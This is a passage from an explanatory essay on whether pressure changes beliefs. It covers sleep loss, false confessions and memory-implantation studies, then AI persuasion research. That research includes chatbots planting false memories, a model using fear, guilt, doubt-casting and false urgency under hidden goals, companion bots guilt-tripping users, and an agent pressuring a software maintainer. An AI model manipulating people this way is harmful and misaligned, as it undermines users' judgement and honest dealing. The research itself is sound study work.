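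The sleep research supports only part of the chain. Krizan and Curran cite work showing that sleep-deprived people rely more on mental shortcuts and reason less deliberately, and in Frenda's experiment sleep loss most affected the people who answered quickly. But neither Frenda nor Blagrove gave participants arguments to assess. A direct test would vary both sleep and argument strength, then check whether sleep loss narrows the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments.

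Baron's account fits the Chinese prisons better than Sargant's does. If tired people follow the cues around them, fatigue could push a man towards the captors' view among believers in a Peking cell and away from it among soldiers who mocked it in a Korean camp. But this explanation is after the fact, and the two groups differed in many other ways.

### Do any of these effects reach convictions?

The memory effects can involve real belief. A trainee who remembers a weapon that wasn't there is probably not pretending, and tired listeners who were sure of their wrong answers may not have been either. But these beliefs are about details, which the person could check against little more than a faint memory. A political or religious conviction is supported by many memories and reasons, and often by friends who share it, so confusing the source of one detail leaves most of that support in place.

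A false detail could matter a great deal if other beliefs depend on it. Someone who wrongly remembers being at the scene of a crime has lost his best reason for thinking himself innocent. Sleep loss could plausibly lead to a sincere confession in this way, but Frenda's experiment recorded only whether participants signed a confession, and the line-up studies tested only recognition.

None of these sleep-loss or survival-school experiments measured a conviction before and after the strain, so they don't show whether exhaustion changes one. Researchers could test this fairly inexpensively by recording people's views on an issue, keeping half of them awake for a night, and giving everyone the same arguments for the opposite view. Everyone would then answer anonymously the next morning, again after two good nights' sleep, and again a month later. If the sleepless group's views shifted more but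 returned once they had rested, fatigue would have changed their opinions only temporarily. The results would support Sargant's theory only if the larger shift remained after a month.

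## False evidence and repeated questioning

Unlike hunger, fear and lost sleep, which can make a suspect want to confess, false evidence can give him a reason to think he is guilty. If a detective tells an innocent man that his fingerprints are on the knife, and the man trusts the detective, he has good grounds for doubting his own memory. An interrogator can change what someone believes about himself this way without impairing his reasoning.

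### Confessing and believing

In 1985 the psychologists Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman sorted false confessions into three types, and *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) still uses their scheme. In a voluntary false confession, a person confesses without pressure from the police, often to protect whoever committed the crime. In a compliant false confession, the suspect knows he is innocent but confesses to end the interrogation, avoid a harsher punishment or gain a reward. In an internalised false confession, he comes to believe that he may have committed the crime, and sometimes develops false memories of it.

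Nobody knows how common internalised false confessions are. The National Registry of Exonerations, an American database of more than 3,600 people cleared since 1989, reports that 13 per cent had confessed, and 23 per cent in homicide cases. These figures include confessions whether or not the person believed them, and leave out everyone whose innocence came to light before trial.

Peter Reilly made the best-known internalised confession. He was 18 in 1973 when he found his mother beaten to death. The police questioned him for hours and told him that he had failed a polygraph test and that the test could not be wrong. At first he said, "This test is giving me doubts right now." Hours later he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it." Later still he described a vivid memory of slashing his mother's throat with a razor. A court convicted him, but he soon won his release and cleared his name.

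When Reilly said it looked as if he had done it, he was inferring his guilt from the polygraph. The memory came afterwards. Many arguments about false-memory research depend on this difference between believing that something happened and remembering it.

Such beliefs often fade once the interrogation is over, which is why Richard Ofshe and Richard Leo preferred the term "persuaded" to "internalised". But some beliefs last. In Iceland in the 1970s, six suspects confessed to two supposed murders after long interrogations in solitary confinement. Five of them came to distrust their own memories deeply, and their false beliefs lasted from a month to several years. In Nebraska, four members of a group later known as the Beatrice Six confessed to a murder after hearing that the evidence implicated them and that they might have repressed their memories. DNA evidence cleared them 20 years later,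 when two still had vivid "memories" of the crime. These cases are clear evidence that beliefs can change durably, but they became known because they were so extreme.

### From accusation to memory

In the Reid technique, the most influential interrogation method in the United States, the interrogator starts by telling the suspect flatly that he is guilty. The interrogator dismisses his denials and presents incriminating evidence, which may be false. Police lies seldom lead American courts to treat the resulting confession as involuntary.

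How much a false test result should weaken an innocent person's belief in his innocence depends on how accurate he thinks the test is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a suspect is 99 per cent sure he is innocent. He believes that a polygraph catches every guilty person and wrongly flags only one innocent person in 1,000. If he is told that he failed, he should now think it about 91 per cent likely that he is guilty. If he knew that the test wrongly flagged one innocent person in five, the figure would be about 5 per cent, so most of the change in his belief comes from the lie about the test's accuracy.

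But few people would start out thinking there was a 1 per cent chance that they had killed someone and forgotten it. If the suspect put that chance at one in a million, he would still be 99.9 per cent sure of his innocence after the same test result. So the interrogator also has to make forgetting seem likely, for example by suggesting a blackout or a repressed memory. In 1982 Gudjonsson and the psychiatrist James MacKeith described how suspects can come to distrust their memories so much that they rely on what others tell them. The police psychologist in Nebraska encouraged this when he told suspects that they had repressed the murder.

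An innocent suspect who accepts that he probably committed the crime still can't describe it. When the interrogator asks where he stood and what he did with the weapon, he has to imagine the answers. *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* is a meta-analysis of experiments in which people had to make up answers to questions they could not answer. It found that the invented answers led to false memories. The studies also suggest that the effect is stronger when the questioner confirms the invented answer. Each retelling then makes the account more familiar, and the suspect may mistake that familiarity for memory.

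### Accusing students of crashing a computer

Kassin and Katherine Kiechel tested the effect of false evidence in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996). Frenda and colleagues later adapted the experiment to study sleep loss. Kassin and Kiechel asked 75 undergraduates to do a typing task at a slow or fast pace and warned them not to touch the ALT key. After a minute the computer appeared to crash, and the experimenter accused the student of hitting the key. None of the students had hit it, and all denied it at first. A second person in the room, secretly working with the researchers, then said either that she had seen the student hit the key or that she had not.

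The experimenter asked the student to sign a confession. Outside, another confederate, who had apparently overheard the commotion, asked what had happened. The researchers counted students as believing the accusation if they expressed guilt to this stranger, who had no obvious power over them. *Individual differences and false confessions* (Horselenberg, Merckelbach and Josephs, 2003) gives the results for each condition.

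| Task and witness | Signed | Believed they had done it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, witness saw nothing | 35% | 0% |
| Fast, witness saw nothing | 65% | 12% |
| Slow, witness claimed to see it | 89% | 44% |
| Fast, witness claimed to see it | 100% | 65% |

Overall, 69 per cent signed, 28 per cent believed they were guilty and 9 per cent made up details of how they had done it. Using signatures to measure belief would have overestimated it by a factor of about two and a half. The false witness roughly doubled the number of signatures, but raised the share of students who believed they were guilty from about one in twenty to just over half.

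The fast task probably mattered because students typing quickly could not keep track of their fingers. Hitting the wrong key is also an easy, innocent mistake. The experiment is strong evidence that false evidence can make people believe they did something minor by accident. It is much weaker evidence that the same could happen with murder, because few people could imagine committing one without noticing.

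The students also lost nothing by signing. In a replication by Horselenberg and colleagues, 34 women were told they would lose 80 per cent of their fee if they confessed. The experimenter herself claimed to have seen them touch the forbidden key, this time SHIFT. Twenty-seven women signed, 14 told a supposed outsider that they were fully responsible, and 19 described when, why or how they had hit the key. The researchers report these as 82, 42 and 58 per cent, which fits 33 participants better than 34. The experimenter accused every woman in the same way, so the study can't show how much the false evidence added.

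The wording of the question explains why more of these women invented details than believed the accusation. Kassin and Kiechel had asked students to recall how the crash happened, whereas Horselenberg and colleagues asked how it could have happened. Someone who doubts that she touched the key can still suggest that her hand slipped while she was reaching for the letter A. An investigator who later reads only her answer may mistake this guess for a memory.

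The women's scores on measures of compliance and suggestibility, including the Gudjonsson scale, did not predict who confessed. The study had so few participants, and so few who refused to sign, that it could easily have missed a real difference. Still, it does not support the idea that only unusually suggestible people are at risk.

Fabricated recordings can be used in place of a false witness. Nash and Wade (2008), in *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, falsely accused people of cheating on a computerised gambling task and either showed them doctored video of the cheating or only told them that it existed. They too obtained internalised false confessions. Convincing fake video takes far less skill to make now than it did in 2008, so interrogators, fraudsters and anyone else can use this method more easily.

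### Implanting memories of a crime

In *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, Shaw and Porter (2015) tried to persuade students that an invented event had happened to them. For some students, the event was a crime that had brought them into contact with the police. The researchers learned about real events in the students' adolescence from their caregivers, and an interviewer then asked each student about one real event and the invented one. The interviewer was friendly but suggestive, and encouraged students who remembered nothing to keep trying and to picture the scene. Shaw said in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Can Be Convinced They Committed a Crime That Never Happened* that three hours of this was enough to produce a false memory.

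Shaw and Porter classified 70 per cent of the students in the crime group as having false memories of the crime. These students' accounts contained the same kinds of sensory detail as accounts of real events. Newspapers took this to mean that most people could be made to remember a crime they had not committed.

In *Deconstructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2018) objected that Shaw and Porter's 70 per cent included people who believed the story but did not remember it. Such a student might say, "If my parents say I stole it, I suppose I did," and guess where it happened. Wade and colleagues reproduced the 70 per cent when they applied Shaw and Porter's coding scheme to the interviews, but the rate fell sharply when they counted only people who reported remembering the event. Similar studies had typically found rates of about 22 per cent.

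Shaw replied that researchers in this field classify false memories in widely different ways, so her study violated no agreed standard. This is fair, but it also means that her 70 per cent should not be compared with lower figures from studies with stricter definitions. Two researchers checking published papers for impossible statistics also found errors in the 2015 article. Shaw blamed imprecise rounding and missing spreadsheet cells, and issued a correction. According to the British Psychological Society, the errors did not alter the main findings.

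I think the recoding weakens the study less than it first appears to, at least on whether pressure changes beliefs. Someone who comes to believe wrongly that he committed an assault has changed his mind about himself, whether or not he can picture it. False beliefs can also affect behaviour. In experiments that suggested childhood experiences with particular foods, such as getting sick from egg salad, false beliefs rather than false memories led to the changes in behaviour. The more serious problem is that some students may only have been going along with a friendly interviewer who seemed to have heard about the event from their parents, and separating beliefs from memories does not remove those students.

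Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, offer a better estimate of how often false memories form. Because the original studies defined false memories so differently, the researchers could not simply average the published rates. Instead, they classified 423 reports from the eight studies by one scheme. About 30 per cent qualified as false memories, and about 22 per cent fell into the stronger categories of "full" or "robust" memories.

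Even 30 per cent may be too high, because researchers made that judgement by reading transcripts. Bernice Andrews led a reanalysis of raw data from a study in which researchers suggested to adults that they had once got lost as children. Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought* reports that her team looked for six core details of the story, such as crying and being helped by an elderly woman. People whom the original investigators had judged to have a false memory recalled an average of only one and a half of these details with any confidence, and 30 per cent recalled none. Some of these people may still have believed the story, even though they hardly remembered it.

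### Why a person's past is easier to change than his convictions

These experiments changed beliefs with at most a few hours of questioning, whereas months of lectures in Korea converted almost nobody. This is partly because the experimenters chose minor beliefs. But the importance of the belief can't be the whole explanation, because questioning also changed Reilly's belief that he had not killed his mother.

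Whether another person could plausibly know better seems to matter more. People expect to forget things, and they know that parents, cameras and laboratory tests sometimes preserve what they have forgotten, so an interrogator can claim to have evidence that settles the matter. No recording could prove that abortion is wrong, so a speaker who wants to change a moral conviction has to offer reasons, which the listener can weigh against their own without trusting the speaker very much.

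People have also usually defended their convictions before, so they have heard the opposing arguments and know some replies. Few have ever had to argue about whether they touched the SHIFT key. Someone falsely accused of a past act often has no reply ready, and the only contrary evidence is a memory that the questioner has just called unreliable.

This suggests that political beliefs are not necessarily harder to change than memories. Many concern facts that the believer has never checked, such as how a senator voted or how many people crossed a border last year. A false document might change these beliefs about as easily as a false witness changes a student's account of his typing. The person's values would probably be harder to change, but someone who accepts enough false facts may come to support a different policy while keeping the same values.

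None of the false-confession or implantation experiments used the same false-evidence tactics on an opinion and a memory of similar importance. The explanation fits the results, but we don't know how large the difference is.

### Chatbots that ask misleading questions

A chatbot can also question people confidently and repeatedly, supply false details and confirm wrong answers. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) tested this with people who had seen a robbery and then answered questions about it, some of them misleading. One group filled in a survey, another talked to a chatbot with a fixed script, and a third talked to a generative chatbot, which composes its own replies using a large language model.

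The misleading questions produced false memories in 21.6 per cent of responses to the survey, 26.8 per cent with the scripted chatbot and 36.4 per cent with the generative one. The generative chatbot's rate was nearly three times that of a control group. Turning the survey into a scripted chat therefore added about 5 percentage points, and letting the chatbot write its own replies added about 10 more.

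The generative chatbot could respond to what people said. It kept suggesting to unsure participants that one robber had a tattoo. In one exchange, it also planted the false idea that the robbers had arrived by car and told the participant that the answer was correct. Confirmation like this seems to strengthen invented memories when it comes from a human questioner. The experiment included no human interviewer, so it doesn't show that AI is especially good at this. A person trained to confirm wrong answers might have done as well or better.

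A week later, 36.8 per cent of responses in the generative group were still false. Participants were no longer talking to the chatbot, so politeness is an unlikely explanation. The figure for the survey group was 29.2 per cent. The paper describes that figure as a share of users and the chatbot figure as a share of responses, so the comparison is shaky. Taken at face value, the gap between the two groups had shrunk from about 15 percentage points to about 8.

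The chatbot of 2024 was far less capable than today's, so we can infer little about current models from its exact rates. But asking a leading question and praising the wrong answer doesn't take much capability, and there is no obvious reason to expect newer models to be worse at it if someone instructs them to do it.

A year later, some of the same researchers tested subtler misinformation in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025). They had 180 people read an article. Some then read a summary of it, others discussed it with a chatbot, and a comparison group did neither. The summaries and chatbots were either honest or misleading, and the misleading ones included a few false details. People who talked to the misleading chatbot had significantly more false recollections than those who read the misleading summary.

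The summary's effect is less clear. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that it increased false memories, but according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the increase could have been due to chance. The misleading versions also made people less confident about details they remembered correctly. This resembles, on a tiny scale, the distrust of memory seen in false confessions. But the researchers tested people immediately, on an article unrelated to their lives, and gave them no other source to check it against.

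AI can also supply the false evidence. In an experiment described by the MIT Media Lab, people looked at photographs and later saw altered versions of them. AI-generated videos made from AI-edited photographs had the largest effect, producing 2.05 times as many false recollections as unedited photographs. People were also more confident in those false memories. Unlike Nash and Wade, the researchers did not use the images to accuse anyone.

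More recent work deals with unintentional errors. Police forces increasingly use generative AI to write incident reports. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) studied how such reports affect memory and whether safeguards help. Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident a day before the next stage of the experiment. The delay makes the test more realistic than showing people the truth and the error minutes apart, because an officer or witness who rereads a report before a trial has usually had time to forget the details it gets wrong.

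## Short conversations with AI, with and without pressure tactics

The chatbots that distorted people's memories changed details people had little reason to defend, such as whether a robber had a tattoo. An AI system that mainly supplies facts can also noticeably shift opinions about public policy in fifteen minutes, though these should be harder to change. This complicates any test of pressure tactics, because if someone changes their mind after a conversation full of guilt and false urgency, the arguments in that conversation may have caused most of the change.

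### How far argument alone moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion by argument. It reports four experiments, three of them on political opinions, with 6,923 people. Each participant rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, and then rated the position again. Participants did not learn whether their partner was an AI or a human. A typical conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic.

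The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to persuade by providing information. They raised agreement by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. The human persuaders raised it less, even though the researchers recruited some very good ones.

| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
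| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 16 hours of paid research, 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance.

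Averages like these could hide a few unusually persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each layperson and debater. None had a larger estimated effect than the AI. The AI also won over more opponents. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting the position, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of human persuaders.

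The setting did favour a machine that writes quickly, because everyone had to type and nobody could paste in text prepared earlier. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade, so we can't tell from the results how the AI would compare with a trusted friend or a family doctor.

### Speed and volume

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. To test whether speed and length explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues had one version of it write short messages at a human pace. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points.

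The researchers randomly chose who talked to the slower version, so this is strong evidence that the AI's lead depended on how much it could write. It is less certain which part of the writing mattered. The researchers think it was the number of factual claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12 when they slowed the AI down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the groups that made more claims persuaded people more, and the correlation was very strong. But the number of claims wasn't assigned at random, and persuaders who make more claims may also be better in other ways.

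Making more claims might help because each one adds a little to the case, because a longer list is more likely to include the argument that suits a particular listener, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case without examining what is on it. Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations with their data. If the last explanation is right, rested people in a paid survey were using the kind of mental shortcut that Baron thought exhausted recruits rely on, and some of the AI's effect would fit the definition of manipulation even though each message looked like an ordinary argument.

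Accurate and inaccurate claims were also associated with about equally large changes in opinion. Whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they had heard was false.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) found something similar with questions that have a correct answer. Participants chose between two answers to puzzles about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of the puzzles with an AI for up to five minutes each. When participants weren't told the right answers, an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for an assistant that was always right. Once participants received the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67 per cent of the time and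 the unreliable one 21 per cent.

The puzzles were hard enough that a separate group of students got only 47 per cent of them right, slightly worse than guessing. Deferring to a confident adviser is fairly sensible for someone who knows that little. But many policy questions are similarly hard, and voters seldom see the correct answer within minutes.

### What remained after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people rated the same positions again after a median of ten months.

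| | Straight after | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The remaining AI effect was small but probably real, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3 points. The remaining human effect was indistinguishable from zero. So one conversation of about 14 minutes with the AI produced durable belief change, on average, but about six-sevenths of the original effect disappeared.

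Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months can hardly come from people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. That seems right for the 1.9 points that remained. The 11 points that faded are harder to interpret. People may have forgotten the arguments or heard better ones on the other side, but some may have agreed with the AI out of politeness and never changed their minds. The follow-up was not part of the original registered plan, and about a third of the participants did not return.

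The AI's arguments kept at least as large a share of their initial effect as the human debaters' did. This is some evidence against the idea that the AI had only overwhelmed people with claims, because psychologists generally expect opinions adopted without much thought to fade faster. The comparison is not very precise, though, because the human effect was so small after ten months.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI's instructions were to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

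About four and a half months later, the same people received another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave this time. The first donation still helps the charity, but it is poor evidence of a lasting change in the donor, just as a prisoner's signature on a peace petition was poor evidence of his politics.

### Taking the facts away

Belief in a conspiracy theory should be harder to change than a policy position, because believers tend to distrust official sources and often have answers ready for the usual objections. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested what makes AI conversations effective against such beliefs by removing one component at a time. Their two experiments included 2,193 American adults, who had each described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and, on average, rated it about 81 per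 cent likely to be true.

In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered that figure by 10.9 points. The variations did the following:

| What the researchers changed | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard conversation) | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
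| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference. Without facts, the AI used stories and metaphors instead, and it more often asked people to think about how their belief affected others. Those methods had about a third of the usual effect. Even that may be an overestimate, because in the second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had only discussed an unrelated subject, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

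Manipulation often depends on hiding the aim, but people who were warned what the AI was trying to do changed their minds almost as much as those who weren't. The experiment could only have detected differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, so the warning may have made the AI slightly less persuasive.

The result with short replies may differ from that of Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that an AI limited to human-length messages lost almost a third of its effect, because the two restrictions were very different in size. Costello and colleagues roughly halved the length of the conversation, to 588 words and about 18 claims. Going by the averages Hackenburg and colleagues report, their restriction cut the AI's side of the conversation from about 1,900 words to about 350, and it made people wait a minute and a half for each reply. Eighteen relevant claims may already include the few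 that matter to a particular believer.

In the second experiment, a single message written for the individual believer lowered belief by 11.8 points, nearly as much as the 14.6 points for a whole conversation. So the AI didn't need to wear people down or build a relationship with them. Costello and colleagues took these ratings straight after the exchange, which is also when policy opinions had changed most in the other experiments.

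Removing evidence from the conversation made the AI much less persuasive in this experiment, so pressure tactics would have to be quite effective to replace it. But the experiment didn't test pressure directly, because an AI can tell a touching story or appeal to someone's concern for others without threatening, shaming or rushing them.

### Propensity and efficacy

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested such tactics directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, using the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro. They measured two things that people often confuse: propensity, which is how often the AI uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or actions change after talking to it, relative to a comparison group.

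The study covered 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each dealt with one of three kinds of decision:

- In public policy, they said how far they supported a proposal.
- In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one.
- In health, they chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

About a third of the participants talked to an AI that was secretly instructed to push one option using specific manipulative tactics. Another third talked to an AI that had the same kind of hidden goal but was not told to use the tactics and was explicitly forbidden to deceive people or invent facts. The rest turned over cards with short arguments on them. These arguments were also one-sided, so the study compares talking to a chatbot that pushes one option with reading biased text.

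Akbulut and colleagues counted eight tactics:

- appealing to fear
- appealing to guilt
- blaming or disparaging another group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception or memory
- making false promises
- pressing the user to conform
- inventing urgency or scarcity

In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the AI's replies contained at least one pressure tactic when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8 per cent did when it wasn't. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and blaming other groups.

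A second AI model did the counting, in the policy conversations only. It agreed with experts on about 95 per cent of clear-cut examples, but with human raters on only 57 per cent of difficult ones. The lower agreement is not surprising, since a claim that a policy will cost lives may be an accurate warning or scaremongering, depending on the policy. The exact rates therefore depend a good deal on how the judge classifies borderline cases. The difference between the rates is more trustworthy, because the same judge scored both sets of replies.

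The lower rate is still substantial. The AI had a goal and was banned from deception, yet it used at least one tactic in roughly one reply in eleven without being told to. When Akbulut and colleagues tested the model with simulated users, the rate was 1.9 per cent when its aim was to help them decide and 22.3 per cent when it had a hidden goal but its instructions didn't mention tactics. Giving the model a side to argue for seems to be enough to produce some manipulation.

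### Did the tactics change more minds?

Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned the AI's way moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. They counted it as flipped if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Cards | AI not told to use tactics | AI told to use tactics |
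|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, talking to the AI had a larger effect than reading the cards, but instructing the AI to use tactics made no statistically significant difference. The same was true for how many people switched funds in the finance task. The tactics made a clear difference on three other outcomes. In finance, the AI with the tactics strengthened more people's existing preference for a fund. In health, it got more people to switch supplements. It also strengthened more existing preferences in health than the AI without the tactics, but only about as many as the cards did.

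Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative tactics doesn't necessarily make an AI more successful. Their figures support that cautious conclusion but not the stronger claim that the tactics do nothing. In all six rows, the AI with the instruction did at least slightly better than the AI without it. Each row also includes only a modest number of people. Among those who initially opposed a policy, the gap was about 4 percentage points, but a rough calculation suggests the true difference could be anywhere from a small loss to a gain of nearly 10 points.

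The comparison may also understate the tactics' effect, because both groups encountered some of them. If the AI had spread its tactics evenly across replies, a five-reply conversation would have included at least one about 84 per cent of the time with the instruction and 37 per cent of the time without it. However, only the AI without the instruction was explicitly banned from deceiving people and inventing facts, so the extra people who switched supplements may have responded to bolder factual claims rather than to pressure. An experiment that gave both versions the same rules about truthfulness would help to settle this.

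Another odd health result is that the AI with no instruction to use tactics strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did. Participants found the health chatbots repetitive, unhelpful and not very knowledgeable, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's built-in caution about medical topics made its arguments dull. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. Where people already had a preference, the tactics may have done little more than raise the AI's poor performance to the level of the cards.

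Actions changed less than beliefs. After a conversation with an AI about policy, about 40 per cent of people agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34 per cent of those who read the cards. Donations to a campaign group barely differed. In the finance task, around 60 per cent put a real bonus into their chosen investment strategy after talking to either AI, compared with 52 per cent in the card group. Instructing the AI to use pressure tactics did not significantly change any of these results.

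Results in India often differed from those in the two Western countries. For example, Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves on policy and health, though fewer strengthened their beliefs. But these figures combine people who talked to an AI with people who read the cards, and they could reflect differences in how people in each country answer surveys or treat small bonuses. They therefore don't show whether Indians are easier or harder for AI to manipulate.

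### Fear, guilt and doubt

Akbulut and colleagues also checked which tactics were associated with which outcomes in the policy conversations. People were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the AI urged when it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them.

The AI chose its tactics during the conversation, partly in response to what the user had said, rather than being assigned them at random. The results therefore don't establish that fear backfires or that doubt works, though both are possible. If the AI turned to fear when a user was resisting, fear would be associated with failure even if it had no effect.

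An invented example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose that 60 of 100 open-minded users and 20 of 100 stubborn users will change their minds, whether or not the AI uses fear. The AI uses fear on 20 of the open-minded users and 60 of the stubborn ones.

| | Users | Changed their minds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard an appeal to fear | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Heard none | 120 | 56 | 47% |

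Using fear appears to make the AI 17 percentage points less successful, although the fear itself had no effect. Casting doubt can instead look more effective than it is. A user who remarks that the newspapers always lie invites the AI to agree, and may also be more willing than most to accept an unfamiliar argument. The topic also matters, because some policies lend themselves to frightening predictions and others to attacks on officials.

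The correlations also come from testing many pairs of tactics and outcomes without correcting for the chance that a few would look significant by luck. They are a reasonable source of ideas for an experiment that assigns tactics at random, but they are too weak to justify telling a safety team to stop worrying about fear as a tactic.

### Results that favour pressure

Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, report much larger effects. Each of their 120 participants completed twelve tasks in which an AI gave advice, some neutral and some invoking authority, urgency, majority opinion or the good of the community. The researchers scored the responses on a "behavioural vulnerability index" from 0 to 1. The score was 0.22 for neutral advice, and under pressure it ranged from 0.46 for appeals to the community to 0.58 for authority. A week later, a second score for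 how far the effect had persisted was 0.61 for authority and 0.32 for neutral advice.

These numbers don't measure belief. If they did, they would be the best evidence that pressure works and lasts. The first index combines whether people followed the advice, how their trust in AI changed, and how emotional their written reflections were. A message that upset someone without convincing them could therefore raise the score. As the formula stands, a fall in trust may also raise the score, so a participant who grew wary of a pushy AI might count as more vulnerable.

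The one-week score is even weaker evidence. Asif and colleagues derived it from a mathematical model based on the spread of epidemics, in which people are susceptible, influenced or recovered. They don't report how many participants came back after the week, and they don't directly compare participants' beliefs before, just after and a week later. Even neutral advice had a persistence score of 0.32, which is hard to interpret as lasting manipulation.

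The paper also contains arithmetic errors. It gives the correlation between the strength of the manipulation and the index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. It attributes a 0.41 share of the variation to the type of advice, but its own test statistic implies about 0.19. The participants came from academic mailing lists and professional online communities. Despite these problems, people probably did follow authoritative advice more often, but the study adds little to what we know about beliefs.

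A chatbot can also affect people's emotions and decisions differently, which is a reason to score them separately. In *The Bots of Persuasion* by Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), 360 people each talked to one of eight charity chatbots that differed in how optimistic, authoritative and emotional they sounded. Those who got a pessimistic chatbot felt worse, cared less about the cause and trusted the chatbot less, yet they tended to donate more. That tendency may not be reliable, because the chatbots' overall personalities had no clear effect on donations. If it is reliable, gloom and guilt could raise money while lowering people's opinion of both the cause and the chatbot, and a study that measured only trust or only donations would miss part of the effect.

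Flattery may be more useful to a persuader than fear. Jones and colleagues found that it was the strategy most strongly associated with success in their conversations about puzzles. Akbulut and colleagues did not count it among their eight tactics, and it puts no obvious pressure on anyone. As with the correlations for fear and doubt, the direction of cause is unclear, because it may be easier for an AI to compliment someone who is already starting to agree. The conversations also lasted only a few minutes, whereas an assistant can flatter its users every day.

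Some companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, respond to a user's goodbye by making the user feel guilty, sounding needy or hinting that they have something more to say. Experiments have found that these replies can keep people chatting after they meant to leave. But staying for a few more messages takes little effort and doesn't show that their beliefs have changed. Someone may stay out of curiosity, or to complain about the message, without believing that the chatbot will be lonely.

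Guilt could therefore be effective at delaying a goodbye but do little to change an opinion about tax. The Chinese interrogators' small demands worked similarly, since a prisoner could give in to each one without adopting the politics behind it. But prisoners in Korea could not leave, whereas users can close an app and may delete it if they feel manipulated.

In a test in July 2026, an AI agent pressured a real software maintainer, who refused. The attempt is evidence of the agent's propensity to use pressure, regardless of the maintainer's response. The refusal is only one observation about the pressure's efficacy. This maintainer may have been unusually experienced at turning down requests from strangers, and another might have agreed.

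## Long conversations and delusional spirals

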